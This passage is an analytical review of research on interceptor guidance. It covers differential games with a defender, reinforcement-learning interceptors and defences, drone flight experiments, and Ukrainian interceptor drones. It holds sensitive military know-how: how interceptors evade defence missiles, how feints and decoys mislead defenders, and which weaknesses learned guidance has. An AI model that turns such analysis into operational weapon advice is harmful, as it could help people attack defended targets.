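The target can also draw the interceptor towards the defender. The interceptor steers in response to the target's turns, so the target partly controls where the interceptor flies. If the defender knows the target's next turn in advance, it can head for where the interceptor is about to be. In *Intelligent collaborative game method for high-speed vehicle with defender* (Guo, Ding and Yue, 2025), a hand-written law steers the defender, while the target learns by reinforcement learning to lure the interceptor.

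### A simplified game with an exact solution

*The Complete Differential Game of Active Target Defense* (Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter, 2020) works out the best strategies for an interceptor, a target and a defender moving in two dimensions. Each moves at constant speed, can change direction instantly and always knows where the others are. The interceptor and the defender are equally fast, and the target is slower. The interceptor wins if it touches the target before the defender touches the interceptor.

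The target can reach any point inside a certain circle before the interceptor, and the defender gets first to any point beyond the line halfway between itself and the interceptor. If the circle crosses this line, the target can survive by running to the part of the circle beyond it. If the whole circle lies on the interceptor's side, the interceptor wins with best play.

In one of their examples, the interceptor starts 3.0 units from the target and the defender starts 6.3 units from it. The target flies at half the speed of the other two. The interceptor hits the target if it follows the optimal strategy. If it uses pure pursuit from the same positions, it loses its advantage after covering about 8% of its original distance to the target, and the defender eventually hits it. The target and the defender don't know the interceptor is using pure pursuit and respond only to everyone's current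 position. Another group had published pure pursuit as the optimal strategy in 2019.

The outcome in this example is close because the circle starts within 0.03 units of the line. An interceptor with a larger lead could chase the target naively and still win. The optimal path is also a collision course, so proportional navigation would probably have done better than pure pursuit.

The assumption that vehicles can turn instantly favours the defender. An interceptor gains nothing by swerving at the last moment if an equally fast defender can turn instantly, but real vehicles take time to turn, so an interceptor that is more agile than the defender may be able to dodge it. Other assumptions favour the interceptor. In this game, it can always fly around a slower defender because the defender has to touch it exactly, whereas a real defender may have a warhead that can destroy it without contact.

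*Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender* (2015) analyses how fast a target must be to guarantee its survival when its defender is faster than the interceptor. If the interceptor cannot reach the target, its best strategy is to get as close as possible before the defender hits it, because it might still cause some damage.

### Interceptors that learn to get past a defender

*A hierarchical reinforcement learning method for missile evasion and guidance* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trained an interceptor to hit a stationary target while a defender tried to stop it. One policy learned to hit the target and another to evade the defender, each given only the observations relevant to its job. A third policy then learned to choose between the two from moment to moment. The combined system succeeded in 100% of test engagements, whereas a single policy trained on the whole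 task could not do it.

The 100% applies to a rather easy opponent, because a stationary target can't lure the interceptor anywhere and the defender always followed proportional navigation with the same constant. The single policy's failure is probably the more useful result, since it suggests that evading the defender and hitting the target are hard to learn together. That failure may also reflect the training set-up, as other groups have trained one policy to do both.

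*Three-dimensional TAD game using deep reinforcement learning* uses the same split between evading and hitting, in three dimensions. Only the interceptor learns in this target-attacker-defender (TAD) game. The researchers vary the starting positions, the target's manoeuvres and the defender's policy, and give the target and defender the better starting positions. This should be a harder test than Yan and colleagues', but the project page shows only training curves and sample flights, with no success rates.

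The project extends a 2025 conference paper, *Modeling Deception in Multi-Robot Target-Attacker-Defender Game via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which several robots attack several defended targets. The attackers learned to feint towards one target and then switch to another. On average, their success rate was more than 70% higher than without deception. The researchers also tried the method on real ground robots. An interceptor can therefore mislead a defender too, though this kind of feint needs at least two targets.

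### Defences trained against an interceptor

Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Game Strategies in Target-Missile-Defender Engagement Using Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained both sides, one after the other. In their two-dimensional simulation, the interceptor can turn harder and respond faster than the target or the defender. It learned against a target that accelerates steadily to one side and a defender that uses proportional navigation. The researchers then tested it with every combination of three target altitudes and three defender altitudes, and in all nine it evaded the defender and hit the target. In the flight they describe in most detail, the defender missed the interceptor by 40 m, and 4.6 seconds later the interceptor came within 1.1 m of the target.

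Next they stopped training the interceptor and trained the target and the defender against it. The defender stopped the interceptor every time in the same nine arrangements. In the flight they analysed, the interceptor swerved too late and at less than full strength. They write that its strategy "seems to be paralyzed" and compare the effect to the small changes in an image that make a classifier fail.

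The studies of evasive targets and decoys did not include this frozen-opponent test. Nine arrangements are too few to estimate a hit rate, but chance is unlikely to explain a change from nine hits to none. The target's manoeuvres and the defender's steering changed at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show that neural networks are unusually fragile, because a defence trained against an interceptor using proportional navigation might have won just as easily.

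One of the nine arrangements exposed a particularly simple failure. Gong and colleagues' policies do not command acceleration directly. They adjust two weights, a and b, in a formula from differential game theory:

command = a × (predicted miss from the target) / t² + b × (predicted miss from the defender) / s²

The predicted miss is how far the interceptor would pass from the other vehicle if neither steered again. The time left until the interceptor reaches the target is t, and the time left until it reaches the defender is s. When a is positive and b is negative, the formula reduces the miss from the target and increases the miss from the defender.

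The interceptor failed when the vehicles met head-on and the target did not manoeuvre. It flew straight ahead and the defender hit it. Gong and colleagues see this as a flaw in the learned strategy, because the network's inputs were all zero or constant. The command formula seems a more likely cause, because when all three vehicles are on one line, both predicted misses are zero, so the command is zero whatever the weights are. Training could not have made this interceptor swerve, although a policy that commanded acceleration directly might have learned to do so.

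Li, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative Guidance Strategy for Active Defense Spacecraft with Imperfect Information*, trained one network to steer a spacecraft and its defender so that they work together. The interceptor can accelerate at 6 g, the defender at 2 g and the spacecraft at 1 g, and the interceptor and the spacecraft approach each other at 15.2 km/s. The pair wins if the defender destroys the interceptor or the interceptor misses the spacecraft. The trained pair won 99% of the time, compared with 87% for a pair using standard optimal guidance.

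The interceptor in these tests follows a fixed rule. It steers for the spacecraft at full strength, and swerves if it predicts that it will pass within the defender's kill radius. In the sample runs, the spacecraft kept changing its manoeuvre to draw the interceptor within the defender's reach. This cooperation may explain much of the gain over the benchmark, which steers each vehicle separately, based only on that vehicle's distance from the interceptor. A fairer comparison would have used a hand-written law for a cooperating pair.

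Although the study is about imperfect information, the 99% comes from simulations in which the defending pair knew everything about the interceptor. The researchers then changed the interceptor without retraining the pair. When the interceptor responded faster than it had in training, the learned pair did about as well as before, while the benchmark's win rate dropped sharply. When the interceptor's maximum acceleration exceeded the 6 g used in training, the researchers called the learned pair's performance "not good enough". This is a serious limitation because a defender often won't know an unfamiliar interceptor's maximum acceleration.

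The result also depends on how the researchers trained the network and when they stopped. When they did not increase the difficulty gradually, the network's win rate reached 99% and then fell to about 70% as training continued.

*Intelligent Pursuit and Evasion Decision-Making in Active Defense Scenarios* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a multi-agent algorithm, which trains several policies in the same simulation, to help an interceptor get past a defence missile and to help the target aircraft evade the interceptor. Training opponents together keeps them from learning against a single fixed opponent, but it can lead to the cycles and forgetting that occur in self-play. The abstract gives no success rates and mentions no test against a newly trained opponent.

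| Study | What learns | Opponent in the test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Interceptor | Stationary target, defender under proportional navigation | Single policy for the whole task | 100% success; the single policy failed |
| *Three-dimensional TAD game using deep reinforcement learning* | Interceptor | Varied target manoeuvres and defender policies | Other training algorithms | No success rate |
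| Gong and colleagues, first stage | Interceptor | Steadily turning target, defender under proportional navigation | None in the nine arrangements | Hit the target in nine out of nine |
| Gong and colleagues, second stage | Target and defender | The frozen interceptor from the first stage | Cooperative differential-game law | Stopped the interceptor in nine out of nine |
| Li and colleagues | Target and defender | Interceptor with a fixed rule | Standard optimal guidance | 99%, against 87% |
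| Chen and colleagues | Interceptor and target aircraft | Not stated in the abstract | Standard multi-agent algorithm | No success rate |

As in the decoy studies, each learned side beat the opponent it trained against, or one much like it.

### When learning improves on game theory

In the simplified game that Garcia and colleagues solved, a learned policy can at best match the exact solution. English and Wilhelm (2021), in *Defender-Aware Attacking Guidance Policy for the Target–Attacker–Defender Differential Game*, trained an interceptor for cases in which earlier guidance laws had failed, and it caught the target in more of them. If it won from positions that the exact solution assigns to the defence, under the same rules, the target or the defender must have made mistakes. A policy that exploits such mistakes is still useful, since real opponents make them. The comparison used fixed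 speeds, fixed starting positions for the interceptor and the defender, and a limited set of starting positions for the target.

Learning is more useful when vehicles respond slowly, measurements are noisy or the geometry changes too much for a simple formula. Many game solutions rely on linearisation, which treats every vehicle as staying close to its initial straight path and becomes inaccurate during hard manoeuvres. Gong and colleagues compared their learned defence with a cooperative law of this type, and the learned defence lost less performance when they added noise to the measurements. The cooperative law also assumes that vehicles respond perfectly to commands, so it performed worse when the simulated response became more complicated. But Gong and colleagues started from the structure of the differential-game solution, so their experiment supports using learning to tune that solution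 more than to replace it.

Differential-game methods have also continued to improve. In *Two-phase differential game guidance scheme against active defensive aircraft in three-body engagement*, published online in October 2025, Wang, Chao and colleagues divide the interceptor's flight into two phases. They first estimate how its chances of hitting the target and of being hit by the defender depend on the predicted miss distances, then choose the distances that give it the best prospects. In the first phase, the interceptor steers to achieve those distances. In the second, it evades the defender and hits the target from a chosen angle.

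This is close to what Yan and colleagues' system learned to do, but it uses a calculated switching time instead of a learned choice. The abstract reports a successful simulation but gives no success rates, and I know of no trial that tests both approaches against the same defender.

Another common argument for learning is speed of computation. Li and colleagues measured about 1,100 commands per second for their network and 360 for a more elaborate game-based law, which they rejected as too slow. Their benchmark, a simple optimal law, reached about 69,000. The gap between 360 and 1,100 may not matter, since the learned interceptor in Gaudet, Furfaro and colleagues' 2020 study issued only 25 commands per second. However, the vehicles in Li and colleagues' study meet at much higher speeds than aircraft do, and the tests ran on a powerful computer that no interceptor would carry.

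Multiple defenders complicate both approaches. *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)* (2026) notes in a short review that a second defender changes the structure of the game and the positions from which each side can win. Gong and colleagues' interceptor observes one target and one defender, so it cannot detect a second defender.

*Risk-Aware Input-Constrained Safe Intercept Guidance Against Multiple Moving Defenders* (Ranjan, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hand-written guidance law for an interceptor facing several defenders, which doesn't need to know their strategies. Each defender is a moving platform that can launch a missile. The danger to the interceptor depends on its heading as well as its distance from the platform. If the missile flies twice as fast as the interceptor, an interceptor heading straight for the platform is in danger from about 1.5 times the missile's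 range, while one flying directly away is in danger only within about half the range.

The law limits how far the interceptor would have to turn to get out of danger, and lets it enter a danger zone as long as that turn stays within the limit. Ranjan and colleagues prove that, for a stationary target, the interceptor stays within the limit if it starts there and the defenders never create a situation that requires a harder turn than it can make. No learned policy in these studies has a comparable guarantee.

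### An interceptor that has never met a defender

Most of the learned interceptors in the studies of evasive targets and decoys trained without a defence missile. None of the studies described here tests such an interceptor against a defence missile, but an interceptor that observes only the target can't respond to one.

Suppose that an interceptor that doesn't dodge hits 90% of undefended targets, and that the defender stops 80% of such interceptors. It then hits 18% of defended targets (0.9 × 0.2). Perfect steering towards the target would raise this only to 20%. Its success rate without a defender is therefore almost useless for predicting its success rate with one.

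An interceptor with a camera might detect the defence missile but not be trained to react to it. It could ignore the defence missile or mistake it for the target, and testing in a simulator that contains only targets would not reveal which it would do.

The obvious remedy is to train interceptors against a defender, and Yan and colleagues' design makes this convenient because the policy that hits the target can stay as it is. But Gong and colleagues' interceptor had trained against a defender and still lost every time to a defender that had trained against it. The defenders used in training would need to be varied and to adapt, for the same reasons that the evaders do.

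The interceptor also needs to sense the defender. Gong and colleagues' interceptor receives the distance, closing speed and direction of both the target and the defender throughout the flight. A real seeker with a narrow field of view may miss a defender approaching from the side while it is pointed at the target, and turning it to search for the defender could make the interceptor lose track of the target.

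## Flight experiments with learned interceptor drones

Several research groups have flown interceptor drones trained in simulation, and three report results that can be counted. Gavin and colleagues, from the French defence company Thales and the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, flew a quadrotor indoors. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2025), at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, trained quadrotors to chase each other in simulation, and added 42 real flights in the 2026 revision of their paper, *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*. Van Hamersveld and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, flew a small fixed-wing aircraft with a camera outdoors.

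The three experiments differ in how much of the engagement was real.

| Study | Pursuer | Evader | How the pursuer located the evader | Success in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavin and colleagues | Real quadrotor | Simulated quadrotor | Exact position, from the simulation | Evader within catching distance of the net |
| Sánchez Roncero and colleagues | Real quadrotor | Real quadrotor | Motion capture | Drones within 0.15 m of each other |
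| Van Hamersveld and colleagues | Real fixed-wing aircraft | Virtual target, then a real aircraft | Simulated camera detections, then the real camera | Within 3 m of a moving virtual target; close enough to a real one that the pilots had to intervene |

Motion capture uses cameras around a room to measure a drone's position and orientation many times a second. It gives the pursuer far better information than any seeker could, so the two indoor studies test steering but not the ability to find the target.

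### A target that stood still

Gavin and colleagues trained one pursuer and one evader for each of two simulated arenas, a large one measuring 40 by 40 by 14 m and a small one matching their indoor flight hall, 8 by 8 by 5 m. Early on, evaders learned to hide along the walls, where a pursuer risks crashing, so the researchers penalised evaders for leaving a smaller volume in the middle.

They then ran 10,000 engagements of up to ten seconds for each pairing of three pursuers and three evaders. One classical pursuer used pure pursuit, and the other used a version of proportional navigation adapted for quadrotors. One classical evader hovered, and the other followed a simple rule that pushed it away from the pursuer and the walls. The table gives the share of engagements that ended in a catch.

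| Arena | Pursuer | Hovering evader | Rule-based evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Large | Adapted proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Large | Learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |
| Small | Pure pursuit | 96.4% | 19.5% | 58.3% |
| Small | Adapted proportional navigation | 97.4% | 19.6% | 37.7% |
| Small | Learned | 90.7% | 71.8% | 78.8% |

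In the large arena, the learned pursuer did best of the three pursuers against the learned evader and by far the worst against a hovering target. It rarely crashed while chasing the hovering target, but it ran out of time in 74% of those engagements.

Gavin and colleagues think the policy had specialised to the evader it trained with, which was always trying to escape. They add that the policy has no memory. It observes both drones' velocities, so it can tell that the target isn't moving now, but not whether the target has hovered for five seconds or stopped a moment ago and is about to dart away. The learned evader sometimes stopped suddenly and then feinted, so a policy trained against it would have had good reason to be cautious about a motionless target, although the researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

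The pursuer trained for the small arena had much less trouble. Gavin and colleagues suggest that the tighter space forced its evader to slow down more often in training, so the pursuer was used to nearly stationary targets.

In the large arena, an opponent who could choose among the three evaders would hold the learned pursuer to 20.7% by hovering, and proportional navigation to 49.2% by using the learned evader. In the small arena, the same opponent could hold both classical pursuers below 20% but the learned one only to 71.8%. The most robust pursuer is therefore proportional navigation in the large arena and the learned pursuer in the small one, partly because the classical laws do not account for walls. Pure pursuit crashed or left the large arena in 73.5% of its engagements with the learned evader. An interceptor in open air has no walls to hit, so some of the learned pursuer's lead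 would probably disappear outdoors.

The training curves levelled off, which Gavin and colleagues take as a sign that the two policies were approaching an equilibrium. The hovering result counts against this, at least in the large arena, where the evader could have lowered the catch rate from 66.5% to 20.7% by switching to hovering. The evader needed no training to exploit this weakness, whereas the attackers that beat KataGo needed a great deal of training to find one.

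In the real flight, a quadrotor chased a simulated evader in the indoor hall. Motion capture tracked the quadrotor, a ground computer ran both policies, and the researchers identified catches afterwards from the logs. The quadrotor flew for 28 seconds without crashing or leaving the arena and caught the evader seven times, an average of one catch every four seconds. The simulated average was close, at 3.8 seconds, although the simulated engagements started from random positions and the real flight was continuous.

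The researchers also compared the drone's actual state after each hundredth of a second with the simulator's prediction. The typical position error was 9 mm horizontally and 3 mm vertically. Such errors would add up over a long prediction, but the policy received a fresh measurement at every step. One flight shows that the policy can steer a real drone but gives little idea of the catch rate. The paper reports no flight against a hovering target.

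### What population training added

A policy trained against only the latest opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones, and Gavin and colleagues proposed population training as a remedy. Gavin and Bronz (2026) then tried it with three pursuers and one evader in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each side trained half the time against the other's latest policy and half against its stored older ones, with prioritised sampling making the hardest opponents come up most often.

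This study was done entirely in simulation. The researchers again ran 10,000 engagements per pairing, and the table shows how often each of the three pursuers caught each kind of evader.

| How the pursuers trained | Rule-based evader | Evader trained against the latest pursuers | Evader trained against a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the rule-based evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Against the latest evader | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
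| Against a population | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The last column slightly overstates the benefit of population training, because those pursuers had practised against earlier versions of the same evader. The middle column is a fairer comparison because the population-trained pursuers had not trained with that evader. They still caught it far more often than the pursuers that had.

The first row is relevant to the missile studies that trained interceptors only against scripted targets. The pursuers in that row caught the rule-based evader 65.2% of the time but the strongest learned evader only 3.5% of the time, mostly because they crashed or left the arena. A missile at high altitude would not fail in the same way, so these rates don't apply directly to missiles, but they show that a respectable score against a scripted target doesn't guarantee success against a learned one.

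The follow-up shows a large gain against moving targets. None of the evaders in this test hovered, so it does not show whether the new pursuers would have caught the hovering target that defeated the earlier pursuer.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained pursuers and evaders in alternating stages, starting with simple opponents. After six stages, a pursuer trained only against the latest evader caught a hovering drone 64% of the time, down from 98% after the first stage. A pursuer that also trained against older evaders caught it 98% of the time. Against an evader that simply moved away, the first pursuer succeeded 47% of the time and the second 81%.

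The 2026 revision uses a new simulator set-up, modelled on the drones the researchers later flew. It compares three training methods over 13 generations: training only against the latest opponent, sampling evenly from a population of opponents, and giving harder opponents extra weight. The researchers tested each method's final pursuer and final evader against opponents from the other two methods, and took the lower of the two win rates as the method's "balanced" score. This score, averaged over three training runs, penalises a method that produces a good pursuer but a poor evader.

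| Training method | Balanced score, fixed start | Balanced score, 60 varied starts |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised population | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Uniform population | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Latest opponent only | 0.27 | 0.15 |

In the first column, the two drones always began about 3 m apart at nearly the same two points. In the second, the researchers varied the starting distance, direction and relative height. The methods ranked in the same order, but every score dropped, and the uniform population's score fell by more than half. So the ranking seems fairly solid, but the scores depend a good deal on where the drones start.

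The pursuer trained with the prioritised method was worse than the uniformly trained one at catching evaders that fly fixed paths, mainly because it had become worse at catching a hovering drone. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues traced this to their training program, which kept a single difficulty score for hovering, circling and figure-eight flight. Suppose, for illustration, that a pursuer catches the circling and figure-eight evaders every time but the hovering one only 40% of the time. Its combined rate is 80%, so the program treats the group as easy and rarely selects it, even though the pursuer needs practice against the hovering drone. When the researchers gave hovering its own score in three further training runs, the pursuer regained its ability to catch a hovering drone.

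Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, report a milder version of the same trade-off. In their simulations, prioritising hard opponents during training made the policies better against learned opponents but slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones. Training only against the latest opponent eventually produced evaders that could no longer get out of the pursuer's view, but training against a population of opponents prevented this. The team also flew the policies on real quadrotors under motion capture and describe evaders getting behind the pursuer, but give no capture counts.

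Even with a population, motionless targets can be missing from training because nobody included them or because the sampling method treats them as solved.

### Forty-two flights with two real drones

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues then flew their policies, without adjusting them after simulation, on two small quadrotors, one pursuing and one evading. Each flight began with the drones hovering at the fixed starting points and lasted up to 12 seconds. A capture required the drones' centres to come within 0.1 m of each other in simulation. The researchers raised this to 0.15 m in flight because the guards around the real propellers can touch before the centres are 0.1 m apart.

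In 31 of the 42 flights, the pursuer used the policy from prioritised training.

| Evader | Flights | Captures | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 5 | 5 | |
| Circling | 5 | 5 | |
| Rule-based, moving away from the pursuer and the boundaries | 5 | 4 | Evader lasted 12 seconds once |
| Flown by a person | 3 | 3 | |
| Learned, prioritised population | 5 | 5 | |
| Learned, uniform population | 5 | 2 | Pursuer left the flight area twice, evader once |
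| Learned, latest opponent only | 3 | 3 | |
| All | 31 | 27 | |

In the other 11 flights, the evader from prioritised training faced other pursuers. It escaped a human pilot in all three flights, a pursuer based on proportional navigation in both flights, the uniformly trained pursuer in two of three, and the pursuer trained only on the latest opponent in one of three.

These results are good for a policy that had never flown before. The pursuer caught its own training partner every time but did worst against the evader from the uniform population, which came from a separate training run. The pursuer may have specialised against its partner, but five flights are too few to establish this, and one of the three failures was the evader's own mistake. In the other two, the pursuer left the flight area, so the evader did not outlast it.

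The pursuer also caught the hovering drone in all five flights, although it had been weak against hovering targets in simulation. The larger capture radius probably helped, since increasing it from 0.1 m to 0.15 m makes the capture sphere's cross-section 2.25 times as large. The flights also lasted two seconds longer than the simulated engagements.

The flight results can't be compared directly with the simulated capture rates, because the flights used a standard starting position, the looser capture rule and the longer time limit. The same method's pursuer caught 10 of 13 in the flights. In simulation, it caught only 43% of learned evaders, averaged over the three training methods, when the drones started at points throughout the arena. The higher rate in flight therefore doesn't mean that real evaders are easier to catch.

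The human pilot's drone moved unlike anything in training but posed little challenge. The pilot steered it with velocity commands, and it never exceeded 1.8 m/s, while the fastest learned evader in these experiments reached 3.7 m/s. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues describe the human-piloted flights as a qualitative check, not a contest between equally agile drones.

The KTH pursuer's median closing speed at capture was 0.73 m/s, because the researchers had trained it to avoid violent collisions. They note that another group used onboard sensing and a physical net to catch a drone moving at 5 m/s. That group had to solve a sensing problem that motion capture removes. Motion capture probably helped the KTH pursuer, because hiding the evader's velocity from it reduced captures in simulation, and velocity is hard to estimate from a camera.

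### Interception by camera in simulation

The Delft aircraft has to rely on a camera. Van Hamersveld and colleagues built it to explore defence against long-range strike drones, which fly too far and too high for most quadrotor interceptors. They trained more than 120 policies during the project and describe only the one that succeeded in flight, so the flight results come from a selected policy.

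In their simulated comparison with proportional navigation and pure pursuit, the camera was noisy, saw only 60 degrees of the scene and sometimes lost the target for seconds at a time. The researchers changed one condition at a time, with 144 engagements for each setting. Three of the conditions show where learning helped and where it did not:

| Condition | Learned | Proportional navigation | Pure pursuit |
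|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly accelerating target | 78% | 54% | 62% |
| Fast target flying straight, at 20 m/s | 70% | not reported as a figure | 92% |
| Approach at 45° | 47% | better than learned | 29% |

The learned policy performed well against accelerating targets, even though they accelerated several times harder than any in training. Approach angle had a greater effect than target acceleration. The policy hit 83% of the time when chasing the target from behind, 47% when approaching at 45°, and 58% head-on.

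Van Hamersveld and colleagues had trained the learned policy mainly on chases from behind, so the other geometries were unfamiliar. They are also inherently harder, because the two aircraft close faster and the target can leave the camera's view almost instantly. Pure pursuit involves no training, yet its hit rate still dropped to 29% at 45°. Proportional navigation was the least sensitive to the angle. Unfamiliarity and difficulty therefore probably both lowered the learned policy's hit rate, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

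The researchers also repeated the tests with a perfect camera that covered half of the surrounding scene and never lost a target inside that view. In the hardest stages of their training programme, the classical guidance laws with the perfect camera did about as well as the learned policy with the realistic one, so better information helped about as much as better steering.

After the flights, the researchers found an error in the training simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. They corrected it and reran the simulated comparisons without retraining the policy, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The policy's hit rate fell slightly after the correction because it had learned to fly a more sluggish aircraft, but the policy was still able to fly the real one. An error that made turning too easy might have caused more problems in flight.

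### From a virtual target to a real aircraft

When an attempt failed during the first flights with the complete system, the researchers couldn't tell whether the policy had steered badly or the camera software had lost the target. To separate the two causes, they flew the real interceptor against a simulated target. A program calculated where an aircraft at given coordinates would appear in the interceptor's camera image and passed the result to the tracking filter as if the detector had found it. This meant the target was always detected while in view.

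The aircraft passed through the position of a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts, judging by the onboard video. In two of those five, the pilot took over shortly before the pass, and the aircraft carried on through. In the sixth attempt, it turned away at about 70 m. The researchers suspect a bad estimate from the tracking filter, but they did not record the filter's output on that flight.

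The next virtual target flew a loop at 8 m/s. This time the researchers counted an interception only if the interceptor came within 3 m of the target, as in simulation. Four of eight attempts succeeded, including passes at 0.3 m and 0.8 m. Two missed by 5.6 m and 7.3 m. The researchers abandoned the other two when the interceptor steered away from the target, probably because the filter had estimated a range far beyond any in the policy's training.

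Finally, the researchers flew the interceptor against a real aircraft of the same type. The target followed a rectangular route while its pilot added evasive turns. The interceptor's pilot pointed the aircraft at the target and handed control to the policy once the camera software detected it. When the two aircraft came dangerously close, both pilots took over to prevent a collision. The researchers count three of the six engagements as successful interceptions.

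In the first engagement, the interceptor chased the wrong object. The detector had found a bird or another aircraft, which the people on the ground also mistook for the target. The detection faded as the policy took control, but the tracking filter kept predicting the object's position. Six seconds into the engagement, the camera had not detected anything for 3.7 seconds, and the interceptor was still flying normally towards the predicted position.

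Van Hamersveld and colleagues present this persistence as a benefit of training with simulated camera dropouts, and it does help when the target is real. In the fifth engagement, the interceptor lost its target for 1.7 seconds and still intercepted it. But the filter's record of the phantom chase looks much like its records of two successful engagements, with a range that starts high and steadily decreases. Neither the policy nor the filter could recognise that no target was there. In training, the simulated camera had missed or misplaced targets but had never produced a false detection.

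A decoy would aim to cause the same error on purpose. The bird, if it was one, wasn't trying to look like an aircraft.

### How close the interceptor came

The three successes against the real aircraft are somewhat uncertain because the target's flight recorder failed 17 seconds after launch, so there is no direct measurement of the distance between the two aircraft. Van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated it from the target's known wingspan and its measured width in a still image from the video. This method gives the distance if the wings are square to the camera. In two cases they also corrected for the angle of the wings, which they judged by eye.

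| Engagement | Estimated from video | Final estimate from the onboard filter | Within 3 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 3.3 m | 3 m | Borderline |
| Fifth | 6.0 m | 4 m | No |
| Sixth | 8.1 m | 6 m | No |

The video estimates may be too large because the researchers chose clear images instead of the closest ones. In the last two engagements, the interceptor later passed underneath the target. The filter's estimates are smaller but provide little independent support, because the filter calculates range from the same camera and nearly the same assumed wingspan.

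Judged by distance alone, the fifth and sixth engagements would not count as hits in the simulator. They came about as close as the 5.6 m and 7.3 m passes that the researchers classed as misses against the moving virtual target. They should not be called misses either, because the pilots broke off the engagements for safety. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the interceptor would have covered the last 8 m in 0.8 seconds, and in that time it might have come closer or passed wide.

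The three results (five of six, four of eight and three of six) therefore each use a different standard. The researchers did not flight-test the classical guidance laws, so the learned policy's advantage over them has been shown only in simulation.

### What transferred and what did not

The flights show that steering trained in simulation can work on real drones without further training. Three groups achieved this with two quite different kinds of aircraft, and the Delft policy worked despite a serious error in the simulator used to train it. The result seems well supported for the kinds of aircraft tested, but most of the evidence comes from small, slow vehicles, and none comes from supersonic missiles, whose aerodynamics are much harder to simulate.

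The transfer to real flight depended on inputs that matched those in training. Early Delft flights went badly when the aircraft's computer supplied flight data at 10 to 20 readings a second, because the policy had trained with 40 to 50. The policy also received the time since the engagement began as an input. In flight, the policy ran continuously in the background while the pilot switched its control on and off, so this time rose far above any value from training, and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input.

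Perception transferred less well. The indoor studies did not test it, because a computer or motion capture gave the pursuers the target's position. In the Delft study, the failures that the researchers could explain came mostly from wrong information about the target. This included the phantom in the first engagement and probably the implausible ranges that led them to abandon two attempts on the moving virtual target. These individual failures are better evidence of a perception problem than the drop from five successes in six to three in six, because the real aircraft also manoeuvred and the samples are far too small to distinguish those rates.

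An unfamiliar opponent can also reduce an interceptor's performance as much as a skilful one. In the large simulated arena, a hovering target reduced the Toulouse pursuer's catch rate much more than a trained evader did. The KTH pursuer also got worse against hovering drones as it improved against hard opponents.

Unfamiliar target behaviour doesn't always make a learned interceptor perform worse. The KTH pursuer caught the human-flown drone every time, and the Delft policy coped with accelerations well beyond those in its training. Unfamiliar behaviour seems to cause trouble when it calls for a different response from the one the policy has learned. A slow, wandering drone still has to be chased in roughly the usual way, but a drone that stops may call for something else, as may an approach from the front when training was mostly from behind.

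This makes it easier to search for a learned interceptor's weaknesses than the Go experiments suggest, because an attacker can try some simple behaviours without a copy of the policy. Developers therefore need to test against simple targets, including ones that do nothing, as well as against a strong evader. Those tests would still not cover an evader trained specifically against the finished pursuer. The KTH evaders came closest, but they trained against a mixture of pursuers, so an evader trained only against the pursuer that flew might have escaped more often than any of them did.

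## Live tests, combat use and why simulated results are hard to confirm

University groups have flown learned interceptors a few dozen times, against targets whose operators were helping with the experiment. In Ukraine, interceptor drones fly thousands of sorties a month against an enemy who keeps changing the targets. The public record of those sorties is large, but little of it concerns learned guidance, and its figures are hard to compare with a simulated hit rate.

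### What Ukraine's interceptor drones automate

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Ukraine began to deploy interceptor drones widely that August, with people piloting them remotely. In June 2026 Varenikova reported in the New York Times that, according to the company SkyFall, its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on attack drones since November, out of thousands of interceptions overall. If "dozens" means fewer than 100 and "thousands" means at least 2,000, AI assisted in less than 5% of the interceptions. These counts come from SkyFall itself, and the report gives no equivalent figures for Ukraine as a whole.

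The share has probably risen since. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, a news agency article on official tests in September 2026, says hits using AI homing had increased tenfold since the start of the year. That count doesn't seem to be limited to interceptors, and the article gives no starting number.

Varenikova describes a SkyFall demonstration against a replica attack drone. The software spotted the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it on his screen. He flew closer until he could see its shape, ordered the system to follow it, then let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button to strike. SkyFall and military commanders insist on this human confirmation, which Varenikova regards as more of an ethical limit than a technical one.

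A second company, MaXon, has automated more of the process. In LB.ua's *Федоров* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, says that a new system automates up to 95% of an interception and has already flown in combat in the Kharkiv region. An operator watches the incoming drones, picks one and confirms the strike, and the system then follows the target and homes in on it. Varenikova, who identifies the company as MaXon, reports that the system cannot yet launch an interceptor by itself. The 95% refers to the share of the work that is automated, and Fedorov gave no hit rate.

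Главком's May 2026 survey of these systems, *Українські дрони навчилися самостійно наздоганяти «Шахеди»*, says that most combine thermal cameras with neural networks trained on thousands of hours of combat flights. More than 30 Ukrainian teams train their models on the government's combat data. The survey doesn't mention reinforcement learning. A sergeant in an anti-aircraft drone platoon told the survey's reporters that reaching the right area and finding the target before the automatic mode takes over was harder than homing.

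None of these accounts describes a fielded interceptor that steers by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. One may exist, since manufacturers publish little about their guidance, but the public descriptions are all consistent with a trained detector combined with a classical guidance law.

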